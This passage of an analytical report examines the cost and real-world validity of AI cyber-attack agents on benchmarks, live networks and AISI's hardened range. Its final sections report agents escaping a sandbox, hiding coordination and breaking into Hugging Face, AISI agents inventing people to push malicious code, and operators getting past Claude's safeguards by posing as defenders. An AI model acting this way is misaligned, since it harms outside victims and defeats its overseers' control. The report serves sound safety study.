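Cost per success also depends on the budget cap for each attempt. It fell and then rose again as AISI and Irregular allowed larger budgets. To see why, suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a task, and every failed attempt runs until it reaches the cap.

| Cap per attempt | Successes | Total spent | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2 | $100 | $50.00 |
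| $4 | 20 | $370 | $18.50 |
| $16 | 25 | $1,290 | $51.60 |

With a $1 cap, nearly every attempt runs out of money after reconnaissance, before the agent can use what it found. Raising the cap to $4 costs another $270 and produces 18 more successes, at $15 each. Raising it again to $16 costs another $920 and produces five more, at $184 each. The average cost per success falls as long as each additional success costs less than the current average, and rises after that. By then, most of the extra money is spent on attempts where the agent made a fatal mistake early or was never going to succeed.

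AISI recommends calculating the cost per success at several caps, because a badly chosen cap can overstate it. It also suggests that the cap with the lowest cost per success is a good place to measure ability without overspending. This second suggestion is harder to accept, because an evaluator who stopped at that cap in the example would miss a fifth of the successes, and AISI's own tests included tasks that models solved only after 10 million tokens.

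A single attempt is still affordable with a high limit on tokens or turns. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns per attempt, and the average cost ranged from under $1 on easy challenges to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest.

Having no cap is worse than having a badly chosen one. Noumi and colleagues describe a scan that normally finished within an hour but once ran for six. Their platform had assigned a search tool to investigate a single parameter without a stopping condition.

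### A worked example

The XBOW tests by Dhakal and colleagues have unusually complete cost records. These are the figures for both of Codex's passes with GPT-5:

| Outcome | Attempts | Average cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 140 | $0.150 | $21.00 |
| Failed | 68 | $0.505 | $34.34 |
| All | 208 | $0.266 | $55.34 |

The total spend of $55.34, divided by 140 successes, comes to about $0.40 per success, well over twice the average cost of a successful attempt. Failed attempts were a third of all attempts but used 62% of the money. A successful attempt ends as soon as the agent finds the flag, while a failed one continues until the agent gives up or reaches the cap.

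With GPT-5.5, successful attempts averaged $0.435 and failed ones $3.474. The agent failed only 16 times in 208, so failures took a smaller share of the money, about 40%, and each success cost $0.72 counting the money spent on failures. Failed attempts cost about seven times as much with GPT-5.5 as with GPT-5, but GPT-5.5's cap was $5.00 and GPT-5's was $0.75. A GPT-5 attempt couldn't cost $3.47, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is seven times as wasteful when it fails.

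These runs are also a real example of the rising part of the curve. Dhakal and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 solved 93 of the 104 puzzles for $1.50 or less each. Spending beyond $1.50 added only a few successes, and each failure cost on average about $2 more than it would have under a $1.50 cap. The 16 failures together added about $32, so the last few successes cost several dollars each.

Dollar figures also depend on the supplier's prices as well as the agent's behaviour. GPT-5.5 used 103 million tokens over its two passes and GPT-5 used 184 million, yet the GPT-5.5 runs cost two and a half times as much. Irregular recommends publishing token counts alongside dollar amounts, because a task that costs $500 now might cost $50 in a year.

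The cost of a success also depends on what counts as one. The 140 successes with GPT-5 came from 81 different puzzles, so each distinct puzzle cost $0.68. That figure would matter more than the $0.40 per success to a client who wants to know about each weakness once. Kassianik and colleagues calculated a cost of $1.16 per solved puzzle for GPT-5.5 on Cybench by dividing the cost of a whole run by the number of puzzles solved in an average pass. But each run made three passes, and its cost must cover all three, because one model's run cost more than the cap allowed for a single pass. Dividing by all 110 successes gives about $0.39.

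A low cost per success can be a sign of a weak agent, because an agent that solves the easy puzzles and quits the rest looks economical. With GPT-5, OpenCode and Pi cost $0.21 and $0.23 per success, about half as much as Codex, but they solved far fewer puzzles. METR (2026) describes two comparisons that avoid this problem: comparing agents' scores at a fixed level of spending, or comparing how much they spend to reach a fixed score. The second can't be used for an agent that can't reach the chosen score at any price.

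### What PentestGPT v2 and MAPTA cost

A planner can save more money than it costs by ending hopeless attempts sooner. MAPTA is the clearest example because David and Gervais published its total cost. It solved 80 XBOW puzzles for $21.38, or $0.27 per success, which is a third less than Codex cost with the same model. Dhakal and colleagues credit the design with reducing wasted exploration. The hints in MAPTA's puzzle descriptions may also have saved some money.

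For PentestGPT v2 with GPT-5.2, Deng and colleagues report these median figures:

| Target | Calls to the model | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One XBOW puzzle | 12 | 3.2 | $0.18 |
| One practice machine | 87 | 42 | $4.20 |
| GOAD | 234 | 186 | $28.50 |

The XBOW figure of $0.18 isn't directly comparable with the $0.486 that Codex spent per puzzle with the same model, GPT-5.2, because the first is a median and the second is a mean. A few expensive failures raise a mean but barely affect a median. Codex succeeded in 166 of its 208 attempts, at an average of $0.247, while its 42 failures averaged $1.429. Its median attempt was therefore almost certainly a success, and probably cost about $0.25 or less. PentestGPT v2 may still have been cheaper, but by much less than the published figures suggest. Its cost per success can't be calculated from a median.

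Deng and colleagues claim that PentestGPT v2 was 1.8 times as cost-effective per success as older systems on XBOW and 1.7 times on GOAD. Both ratios come from the number of calls to the model, not from prices. On XBOW, PentestGPT v2 made 12 calls per puzzle and solved 85%, or about 14 calls per success. The older systems made 15.6 calls on average, and the best of them solved 61%, which gives about 26 calls per success. On GOAD, PentestGPT v2 made 18% more calls but compromised more than twice as many machines. One call may contain far more text than another, so a system that makes fewer calls isn't necessarily cheaper.

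A full GOAD run cost $28.50 and took over four of the five machines, at about $7 per machine. PentestGPT v2 never controlled the whole network, so by that standard it has no cost per success. The $28.50 is hard to reconcile with the cost of the whole evaluation, which Deng and colleagues estimate at $2,760 for 10,620 runs. That is about $31 for each pass through all three benchmarks, whereas the medians above imply about $102 for a pass by PentestGPT v2. Other models and systems may have been cheaper to run, but the older systems made a similar number of calls.

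### Attack and defence

So far, spending more has usually produced at least a few more successes. *Beyond Success Rate*, the July 2026 study by Kassianik and colleagues, tested whether this also holds for defensive work. Its defensive benchmark, BOTS v1, comes from a public competition in which analysts investigate a hacked website and a ransomware infection. The agents had to answer 31 questions by searching the victim's activity logs. They could also look up outside information, such as who had owned a web domain, and some lookups cost money.

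The researchers recalculated the scores for completed attempts as if each attempt had been capped at $0.80. The table compares those scores with the original ones for three models, all of which had a cap of $2.10.

| Model | Offensive puzzles | Defensive investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% → 74.4% | 91.3% → 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% → 86.3% | 73.0% → 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% → 94.0% | 74.1% → 81.0% |

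Kassianik and colleagues conclude that extra spending helps agents with offensive tasks but does little for defensive ones, where careful use of tools matters more. On an offensive puzzle, more money lets an agent explore for longer and recover from false starts. In a defensive investigation, the extra money often goes on more searches after the agent has overlooked the important field in the logs.

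The table supports this less clearly than the conclusion suggests. GPT-5.5 gained more on defence than on offence, where it had little left to gain. Opus 4.8 also had little left to gain on defence, since it was already above 90% at $0.80. DeepSeek v4 Flash is the best evidence, because it had plenty of room to improve on defence but earned no points from answers that cost more than $0.80.

The researchers also doubled that model's defensive cap to $4.20, but its score rose by only 0.9 points, well within the range of chance. The model didn't use the extra money, as the run with the higher cap cost $39.29 in total, compared with $43.50 for the original run. It made more tool calls, 4,938 instead of 4,450, which suggests that extra searching achieved little. A separate limit on the number of messages stopped 14 of its 93 attempts, so some may have ended before they could benefit from a larger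 budget.

The argument for careful tool use relies mainly on comparisons between models. Opus 4.8 had the highest defensive score with 603 tool calls, about six or seven per attempt, while DeepSeek v4 Flash made about 48 per attempt. But on offence, DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving puzzles after more than 800 calls. A more skilled model may also need fewer calls, so Opus 4.8's low count could be a result of its skill rather than the cause.

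Memory is another possible explanation, because the benchmark has been public since 2017. When Kassianik and colleagues gave six models only the questions and no tools, three of them, including Opus 4.8, still earned at least half the points. But memory can't explain everything. Claude Fable 5 earned only 14.6% of the points from the questions alone but 88.4% with tools, and it made even fewer calls than Opus 4.8. The investigations were also easier than real ones in one respect, because 23 of the 31 questions came with the correct answers to earlier steps.

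### When a score reflects policy

Fable 5 scored zero on the offensive puzzles because it refused all 117 attempts before using any tools. The score therefore reflects its developer's restrictions on offensive work and doesn't measure the model's ability to do it. Five of its 93 defensive attempts also involved a refusal, although the task there was to investigate an attack.

Kassianik and colleagues count a refused offensive attempt as a failure. This makes sense for predicting what a service will do in practice, since a refusal leaves the work undone, but less sense for measuring ability. Noumi and colleagues instead class attempts that a provider has blocked as "unscoreable", along with attempts that ended in a technical error.

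Leaving refusals out can mislead in the opposite direction. Another model refused 106 of its 117 offensive attempts and solved the other 11, so its score was 9.4% with refusals counted as failures and 100% without them. Those 11 may have been unusually easy or looked less like attacks. About two weeks later, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, the same model scored 87.2%. The researchers don't attribute the whole change to verification, because the provider's systems may also have changed, and a related model's score fell over the same period.

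Refusals also distort costs. The first run of that model cost $1.55 in total, or $0.14 per success, which is very cheap only because a refusal uses almost no tokens.

### What the figures leave out

In January 2026, Fortune's *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business* reported that agents had completed security challenges for under $50 in model fees, work that would cost close to $100,000 if humans did it. In the underlying study, *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, which Irregular conducted with the security company Wiz, agents solved nine of ten web challenges based on real incidents. Each success cost under $1 on six of the solved challenges and between $1 and $10 on the other three.

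The study lists the bounties, or rewards for reporting a flaw, associated with eight of the challenges, but it doesn't estimate what human testers would have charged. The bounties total $92,300, including $12,000 for the one challenge that no agent solved. If the $100,000 figure comes from these bounties, the comparison is between the price of tokens and the value of a finding, not the cost of a tester's time.

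The prices were also low partly because someone had already chosen the right website. When the researchers gave the agents a whole domain to search, a success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much and the agents found fewer of the flags. The figures exclude the cost of building the agent, adapting it to a target and paying people to supervise it. Kassianik and colleagues similarly leave out servers, storage and the time analysts would spend reviewing the answers.

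Human review may well be the largest missing cost. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week project in which the institute's staff used several models to test a copy of its own research platform. One model found a serious five-step attack for under £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. Having a coding agent review the source code was the easiest method to set up, but it took the most human time because many of the problems the agent reported were minor, impossible to exploit or the result of deliberate design choices, and only the most experienced engineers could tell which ones mattered.

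False alarms raise the cost of each real weakness found, because someone has to check every finding. If each check takes an engineer an hour, it costs about $60 at the average tester's salary that Lin and colleagues quote, $125,034 a year. Only 55% of ARTEMIS's findings were valid, so checking would cost about $109 for each real weakness, as much as six hours of the system's model fees at $18.21 an hour. XBOW and Cybench don't have this cost because a program checks the flag. Irregular found that agents without a flag to look for reported more false positives and exaggerated minor findings.

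A model can do some of the checking, but people are still needed where mistakes have serious consequences. Anthropic had Mythos Preview filter its own reports and still paid professional contractors to validate each one before sending it to the software's maintainers. The contractors' severity rating matched the model's exactly in 89% of 198 reviewed reports. Carlini and colleagues say they may eventually have to relax this review because there are so many findings.

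The formula also leaves out **damage**. It counts only the token cost of a failed attempt, even if the attempt crashes a client's server. Irregular points out that an attacker's failed attempt can alert the defenders or permanently close the route, in which case the chance of succeeding within a few attempts matters more than the average price.

Researchers also pay for repeated evaluation. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, testing one model ten times on each of 100 tasks would cost $10,000, and each additional model would cost the same. Spending less weakens the evidence. Irregular contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 of tokens with one that the evaluator abandoned after $2.

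## How far test results carry over to real networks

An agent that fails to solve a puzzle after spending $10,000 on tokens has missed a solution that somebody designed, but an agent that spends the same amount on a client's network may find nothing because the network has no exploitable vulnerability.

Most machines on a real network have no serious weakness, so even a low rate of false alarms is a problem. Suppose 20 machines out of 8,000 have a serious weakness, and an agent recognises 90% of these but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. It will report 18 real weaknesses and about 80 false ones, so fewer than one report in five is correct. The same agent might score 90% on a puzzle set, where every target has a weakness and a wrong answer usually carries no penalty.

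Mistakes carry more risk on a defended network than in a test range that nobody is watching, where an agent can fail a hundred times and lose only tokens. If each action had a 1% chance of alerting a defender, an attack of 32 actions would go unnoticed 72% of the time, but one of 300 actions only 5% of the time. Token counts don't include this risk, and most tests can't detect the advantage an agent might gain by planning well enough to take fewer steps. The risk matters less in a penetration test where the client has warned its security staff than in a criminal attack.

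Success is also harder to recognise on a real network, where there is no flag to find. Irregular points out that a flag makes grading easy and also keeps an agent working after partial progress. Without one, an agent may find something minor and stop. People can supply some of the missing judgement. When AISI tested models on its own cloud systems, the methods that took more human effort gave more conclusive results.

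Finally, a tester on a real network has to avoid breaking anything. Lin and colleagues warn that even a large network scan, a common first step, can disrupt services that people depend on, and that some attacks can alter or delete data. During their trial on a university network, a researcher watched the agents at all times and could stop them, and a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network. No agent went outside the permitted scope.

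### ARTEMIS and ten professional testers

That trial is one of the few direct comparisons between agents and professionals on a live network. The university had strict rules on patching and scanned its roughly 8,000 machines for weaknesses every month. Besides the agents, Lin and colleagues recruited ten professional testers, paid each of them $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours' work. These are the results, with the professionals grouped where they took neighbouring places:

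| Place | Tester | Valid findings | False alarms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 | 0 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixture of models | 9 | 2 | 95.2 |
| 3–6 | Four professionals | 7–13 each | 0 | 65.0–90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 5 | 53.2 |
| 8–10 | Three professionals | 4–6 each | 1 in total | 39.0–53.0 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 4 | 3 | 38.6 |
| 12–13 | Two professionals | 3 each | 1 in total | 25.4–26.4 |
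| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 3 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second, beating nine of the ten professionals. It would still have come second on severity alone, without the extra points for technical complexity, but behind a different professional. However, each version ran only once, and the researchers accept that their sample was too small for statistical tests. The overall winner had also done a lot of reconnaissance before the official start.

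The professionals found 49 different weaknesses in total, but no one found more than 13. Most people found the same two, while most of the others were each found by only one or two people. Ten hours is evidently too short for anyone to cover such a network, and real tests usually last one or two weeks. Some of the differences in score may therefore be due to where each tester happened to look.

The professionals submitted 71 findings, of which two were false. The two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22, of which seven were false, even though ARTEMIS has a component for checking findings. In one case, it reported that it had logged in to a system when every attempt had failed. The server had responded to each failed login by sending the agent back to the login page without an error message, and the agent took this as a success. A person looking at the screen would have recognised the login page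 immediately.

**Graphical interfaces.** Eight of the ten professionals found a critical weakness in a tool for controlling computers remotely. The tool has a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS couldn't use well because it works through text commands. It looked up known problems with the software, reported some minor ones and moved on. Working through text also helped ARTEMIS once, when both versions found a weakness in an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers refused to load its web page.

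When a scan revealed something interesting, ARTEMIS immediately assigned another agent to investigate it, and at one point it had eight running. This avoided the mistake of one professional, who noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. But ARTEMIS tended to report a finding and move on, while the best professionals used each weakness to get further into the network.

Lin and colleagues later gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses that people had found but it had missed. It found all four at least once, but when the researchers told it only which machine to examine, it found at most one. They conclude that ARTEMIS has more trouble recognising where an attack is possible than carrying one out. The researchers tried each level of hint only once, but the results fit the argument that agents need help deciding where to look.

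The other agents had less chance to show what they could do, because Codex and CyAgent stopped within two hours, while the professionals kept submitting findings throughout their time. These two agents mostly reported what an automated scanner would find. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, but ARTEMIS, which used some of the same models, never did. Whether an agent refuses therefore depends on its scaffold and instructions as well as its model.

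### What the $18 an hour bought

Lin and colleagues contrast the $18 an hour that one version of ARTEMIS cost with about $60 for a professional. That version came seventh, and the version that came second cost $59 an hour, so the study doesn't show that an agent can beat nine out of ten professionals at a third of the price.

Cost per valid finding is a fairer comparison. Over the ten hours that counted, model fees came to about $30 per valid finding for the cheaper version of ARTEMIS and $66 for the better one. Ten professionals working ten hours each at $60 an hour would cost about $87 per valid finding. If an engineer needed an hour to check each submission, the totals would rise to about $140 for the cheaper version, $139 for the better one and $149 for the professionals. On that assumption, checking false alarms would use up nearly all of ARTEMIS's saving.

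These totals also leave out the person who watched the agents. At $60 an hour, supervision would cost more than the cheaper version's model fees, though one supervisor could perhaps watch several agents at once. The researchers also paid their professionals $2,000 each, well above the average wage. How much an agent saves on a live network therefore depends heavily on how far the client trusts it to work alone.

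The trial couldn't show whether ARTEMIS would have got past active defenders, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked.

### When agents choose their own targets

Irregular and Wiz tested more directly how a wider choice of targets affects agents. The agents had solved nine of the ten web challenges when given one website at a time. When they had to search the whole domain, they no longer found all nine flags, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much.

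The higher cost was still only $1 to $10 per success, which would hardly matter to most clients. According to Irregular, the cost rose because the agents jumped between websites, tested for superficial problems and seldom followed a promising lead very far. A human tester narrowed the search as interesting signs appeared. Deng and colleagues would call the agents' behavior a planning failure, since the agents had already shown that they could carry out the attacks. Irregular expects better task tracking to help, which supports the case for structure, but it also expects better models to improve results.

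The broad search was probably easier than attacking a real network, because it kept the flags and the researchers had planted a weakness in every challenge. Codex, using the newer GPT-5.5 in both tests, did far worse on the real web applications in AgentCyberRange than on XBOW. More specific hints about where to look roughly doubled its AgentCyberRange score, so searching was a large part of the problem. Even with those hints, Codex still failed on two-thirds of the weaknesses.

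An agent can also search too narrowly. In a real incident, Irregular and Wiz asked an agent to work out how an attacker had got into a company's system, and gave it three locations on the server to start from. It made about 500 tool calls in an hour, all on those three locations, and found nothing. A human investigator then searched much more widely and found the attacker's way in after about five minutes. The investigator had an advantage, because they had watched the agent fail and knew that those locations were unpromising. The agent might also have done better without the starting points. Irregular's explanation is that agents trust their instructions too much and treat partial results as the limits of the search.

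Irregular concluded from this study that having humans direct the work and AI carry it out was the best approach available, and probably where the field was heading. The study used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which date from mid to late 2025.

### Zero Energy

A year later, AISI tested whether newer models could direct a whole attack on a well-defended network. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 1 December 2026) introduced a cyber range, Zero Energy, that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI tried to make the network secure and planted no route for the agent to find. Its earlier range, The Last Ones, had such a route, and AISI describes the company in that range as weakly defended.

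AISI spent five months designing and building the range with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate Windows environments, for corporate, management and research systems, with protections such as encrypted internal traffic and a dedicated machine for administrators. The agents started with a connection to the network but no login details. Their instructions were to gain administrative control of the research systems, with no advice on how to do it.

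| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the quickest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. That run made the headlines, but the median cost of a run with the same model was $168, more than three times as much. This is still less than the cost of three hours of a professional tester's time at $60 an hour.

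The models also worked in a way that AISI had not seen on any of its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the defended services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. In a sense this is still trial and error, but the agents chose many of the trials to answer a particular question instead of just varying a command until it worked.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that a test with no planted route is hard to interpret. If AISI had tested only that model, it couldn't have known whether the network was secure or the model was too weak. Two newer models succeeded, which showed that the network was vulnerable. A client whose agent finds nothing is in the same position as AISI would have been, and may learn of a vulnerability only when a better agent or a criminal breaks in.

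### How realistic the test was

Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than AISI had planned or than a real network would be:

- **Safeguards:** AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them.
- **Defenders:** automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team, human or AI, responded to an attack.
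- **Starting position:** a configuration error gave the agents better access to the internal network than AISI had intended.
- **Security settings:** the machines had no security updates from September 2026 or later, and one Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- **Size:** the network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

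Switching off the safeguards makes the test a better measure of the models' ability, since AISI might otherwise have measured mainly how often they refused. It also makes the results less informative about misuse of the public versions. The small size of the network eases the search problem that Irregular found, because an agent has fewer irrelevant machines to waste time on.

The configuration error is the most awkward, because it means part of the hardening didn't work as designed, which affects the claim that the models broke into a hardened network. But the error can't fully explain the break-ins, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range. Real networks also contain accidental errors like this, and finding them is part of a penetration tester's job. The result is therefore still good evidence that the models can find an unintended route, but weaker evidence that they could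 have broken in if every defence had worked.

The number of runs can also make the results look more certain than they are. Twelve successes in twelve runs are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. More importantly, all 23 successes were on the same network. They show that the models could beat that network very reliably, but the models might find no route through a second hardened network.

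### Sceptical and alarmed readings

After Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, Bowley argued in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (April 2026) that AISI's findings were more measured than Anthropic's description of a "watershed moment". He accepted that progress was real, but pointed out that AISI still advised getting the basics right, such as installing updates and controlling access. He also noted that the most common successful attacks target people rather than relying on technical skill.

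Zero Energy weakens the part of the sceptical case that rests on the earlier range being poorly defended. It doesn't affect the point about people, because the range had no users to deceive. Basic security also still matters, since the NCSC found in November that real AI-assisted attacks were exploiting only familiar weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

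Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, published in September, gives a better reason for caution. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on short tasks that simulated network attacks, but only 52% on tasks that involved evading detection. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and 51%, so the newer model had barely improved at evasion, the skill that Zero Energy tested least. GPT-6.2 Astra, which is more recent, may be better at evasion. If it isn't, a security team that watches its network closely may have a much better chance than AISI's results suggest.

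Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra couldn't successfully attack "fully hardened targets". Less than three months later, AISI reported that the same model had solved a hardened network every time it completed a run. The two findings may not conflict, because Irregular's targets may have been better protected, and AISI's range had weaker protection than planned. Still, claims about what models can't do may need qualifying within months. Short tests also have limits, since the two models were only six percentage points apart on Irregular's network tasks but at opposite extremes on Zero Energy.

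In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, argues that progress in AI changes the risk for all organisations. According to 陈 (2026), in *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”*, an article by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, Haigh thinks it possible and even likely that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks, given the level of security that the NCSC usually sees. The same article reports that AISI regards its results as a lower limit on the models' ability. Part of the reason, according to Zorz, is that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

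OpenAI, which made the models, has its own threshold for this level of ability, called "Critical". A model reaches it if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". According to Constantin, AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's view that both newer models are Critical. Zero Energy is closer to a test of the second criterion, because the agents had only a goal and had to develop their own methods. A single simulated company can't show that a model could break into many real critical systems.

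There is also evidence that models find weaknesses in systems outside the laboratory. *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that UK government departments found more than 400 weaknesses while testing the latest models in the first half of the year. This shows the ability is useful in practice, but people took part in those events, and the count doesn't show how many weaknesses the models missed.

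Haigh's claim that some networks are vulnerable is modest and well supported, because many companies have weaker technical defences than Zero Energy and the models did not need a planted attack route. It would take different evidence to show that an agent could stay hidden from an alert security team, work through thousands of irrelevant machines or avoid causing damage.

### Which earlier claims no longer hold

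Some limits that researchers described as recently as 2025 no longer hold. Lin and colleagues wrote that existing agents other than ARTEMIS couldn't sustain more than ten hours of continuous work. A median run of GPT-6 Astra lasted more than four times as long and succeeded. Irregular and Wiz found that agents repeated variations of a failed method where a human would change strategy, and recommended human direction. On Zero Energy, the models changed their approach in response to experiments and finished without human direction. An agent can therefore carry out a complete attack on a hardened network by itself, at least when nobody is defending the network in real time.

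AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", but the two models beat it the first time AISI tested them.

ARTEMIS's problems with false alarms and graphical interfaces also date from 2025, and newer models may have fewer of them. Lin and colleagues expected many of these problems to disappear with agents that can operate a screen. Zero Energy doesn't show how often agents raise false alarms, because it gave them one goal with a clear test of success. A client usually wants a list of everything that needs fixing, and an agent that always reaches one goal could still produce a list full of mistakes.

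## Risks from misuse and from agents that exceed their authorisation

An agent that can break into a hardened network by itself would be useful to a criminal, but no criminal was behind the best-documented intrusion of 2026. AI agents create at least three risks. People can use them for crime or espionage. An agent doing authorised work can go beyond what its operators meant to allow. An outsider can also use the text an agent reads to mislead it into acting against its operator.

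The two risks have different remedies. Refusing to serve suspicious customers may hinder a criminal, but it does not stop an agent at a trusted laboratory from exceeding its authorisation. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* makes a similar distinction between agents that attackers redirect and agents that start attacking without being told to.

### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using its models to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

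Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and then made decisions at a few points:

- whether to move from reconnaissance to an actual attack
- whether to use stolen passwords to reach further systems
- which data to take and keep

In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The 80–90% figure therefore measures the agent's share of the labour, and an operator who spends ten minutes deciding whether to attack a government agency has still made the most important decision.

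The agent also produced false findings, including passwords that didn't work and publicly available information presented as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. False findings also waste the time of penetration testers' clients.

The operators got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for security firms doing defensive tests. This is hard for a model to guard against, because it can't verify the written authorisation that makes a penetration test legal.

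The campaign doesn't settle the argument about structure, because the group ran Claude Code, a general coding agent, inside a framework that kept records and moved the attack from one phase to the next over several days. Nobody outside the group knows how well the agent would have done without the framework. Anthropic is also the only source for most of the story, and it could see only what its own models did and didn't name the victims.

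Public evidence of misuse in 2026 is more scattered. Expert Insights mentions in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead" Of Threats* that Google disrupted the first campaign built on an AI-developed attack against a previously unknown flaw. Such attacks may still be rare, since the AI-assisted attacks the NCSC had seen by November exploited only familiar weaknesses.

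### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced what looked like another such campaign. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous agent system had broken into part of the company's production systems over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models on its site. The company reported the attack to law enforcement but didn't know who was behind it or which model the agents used.

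Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were its own. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and the agents weren't supposed to have internet access. The agents found a way to get online, inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

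OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives a longer history:

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs began leaving messages for each other on a shared internal service, and some reached the internet |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of the shared service, and shut it down |
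| 7 July | Security tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack that Hugging Face had disclosed |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports a total of about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, or one every 12 seconds.

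OpenAI's monitoring raised alarms before the break-in. On 27 June people looked at the evidence and decided to let the test continue. On 5 July they fixed the faults they had found, but the people in charge of incident response did not learn why the agents' messages to each other mattered. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and took no payment from the company. They looked mostly at 7–13 July, and OpenAI's own investigation process was outside their scope, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone.

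The generous budgets that help evaluators find the limit of a model's ability also give the model more time to look for a way around the task. Agents were more likely to join in the incident when OpenAI let them reason for longer. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. The effect of longer reasoning is hard to separate from the effect of unsolved tasks, because agents tend to work longer on tasks they can't solve.

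OpenAI has since stopped all work with the prototype, disabled ExploitGym and restricted outgoing connections from its research systems. It has also extended automated monitoring of the models' reasoning to training and evaluation runs. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

### AISI's 19 unsanctioned actions

A week after OpenAI's announcement, AISI discovered that agents in one of its tests had been acting against real people and organisations. It disclosed this in August in its *Incident Report* (2026). The test compared two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's scope.

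| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent messages to real people, and some of the messages contained harmful files. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on somebody being careful.

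Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs (21%), but this is not a reliable estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Most of the unauthorised actions belonged to one long line of activity, and later agents picked up accounts and messages that an earlier one had left behind.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this case didn't involve an escape. It had also switched off the developers' safeguards and hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete without going beyond its scope. But AISI points out that agents also went beyond the scope in runs where they had everything they needed. It can't yet say how far the agents understood that they were deceiving real people.

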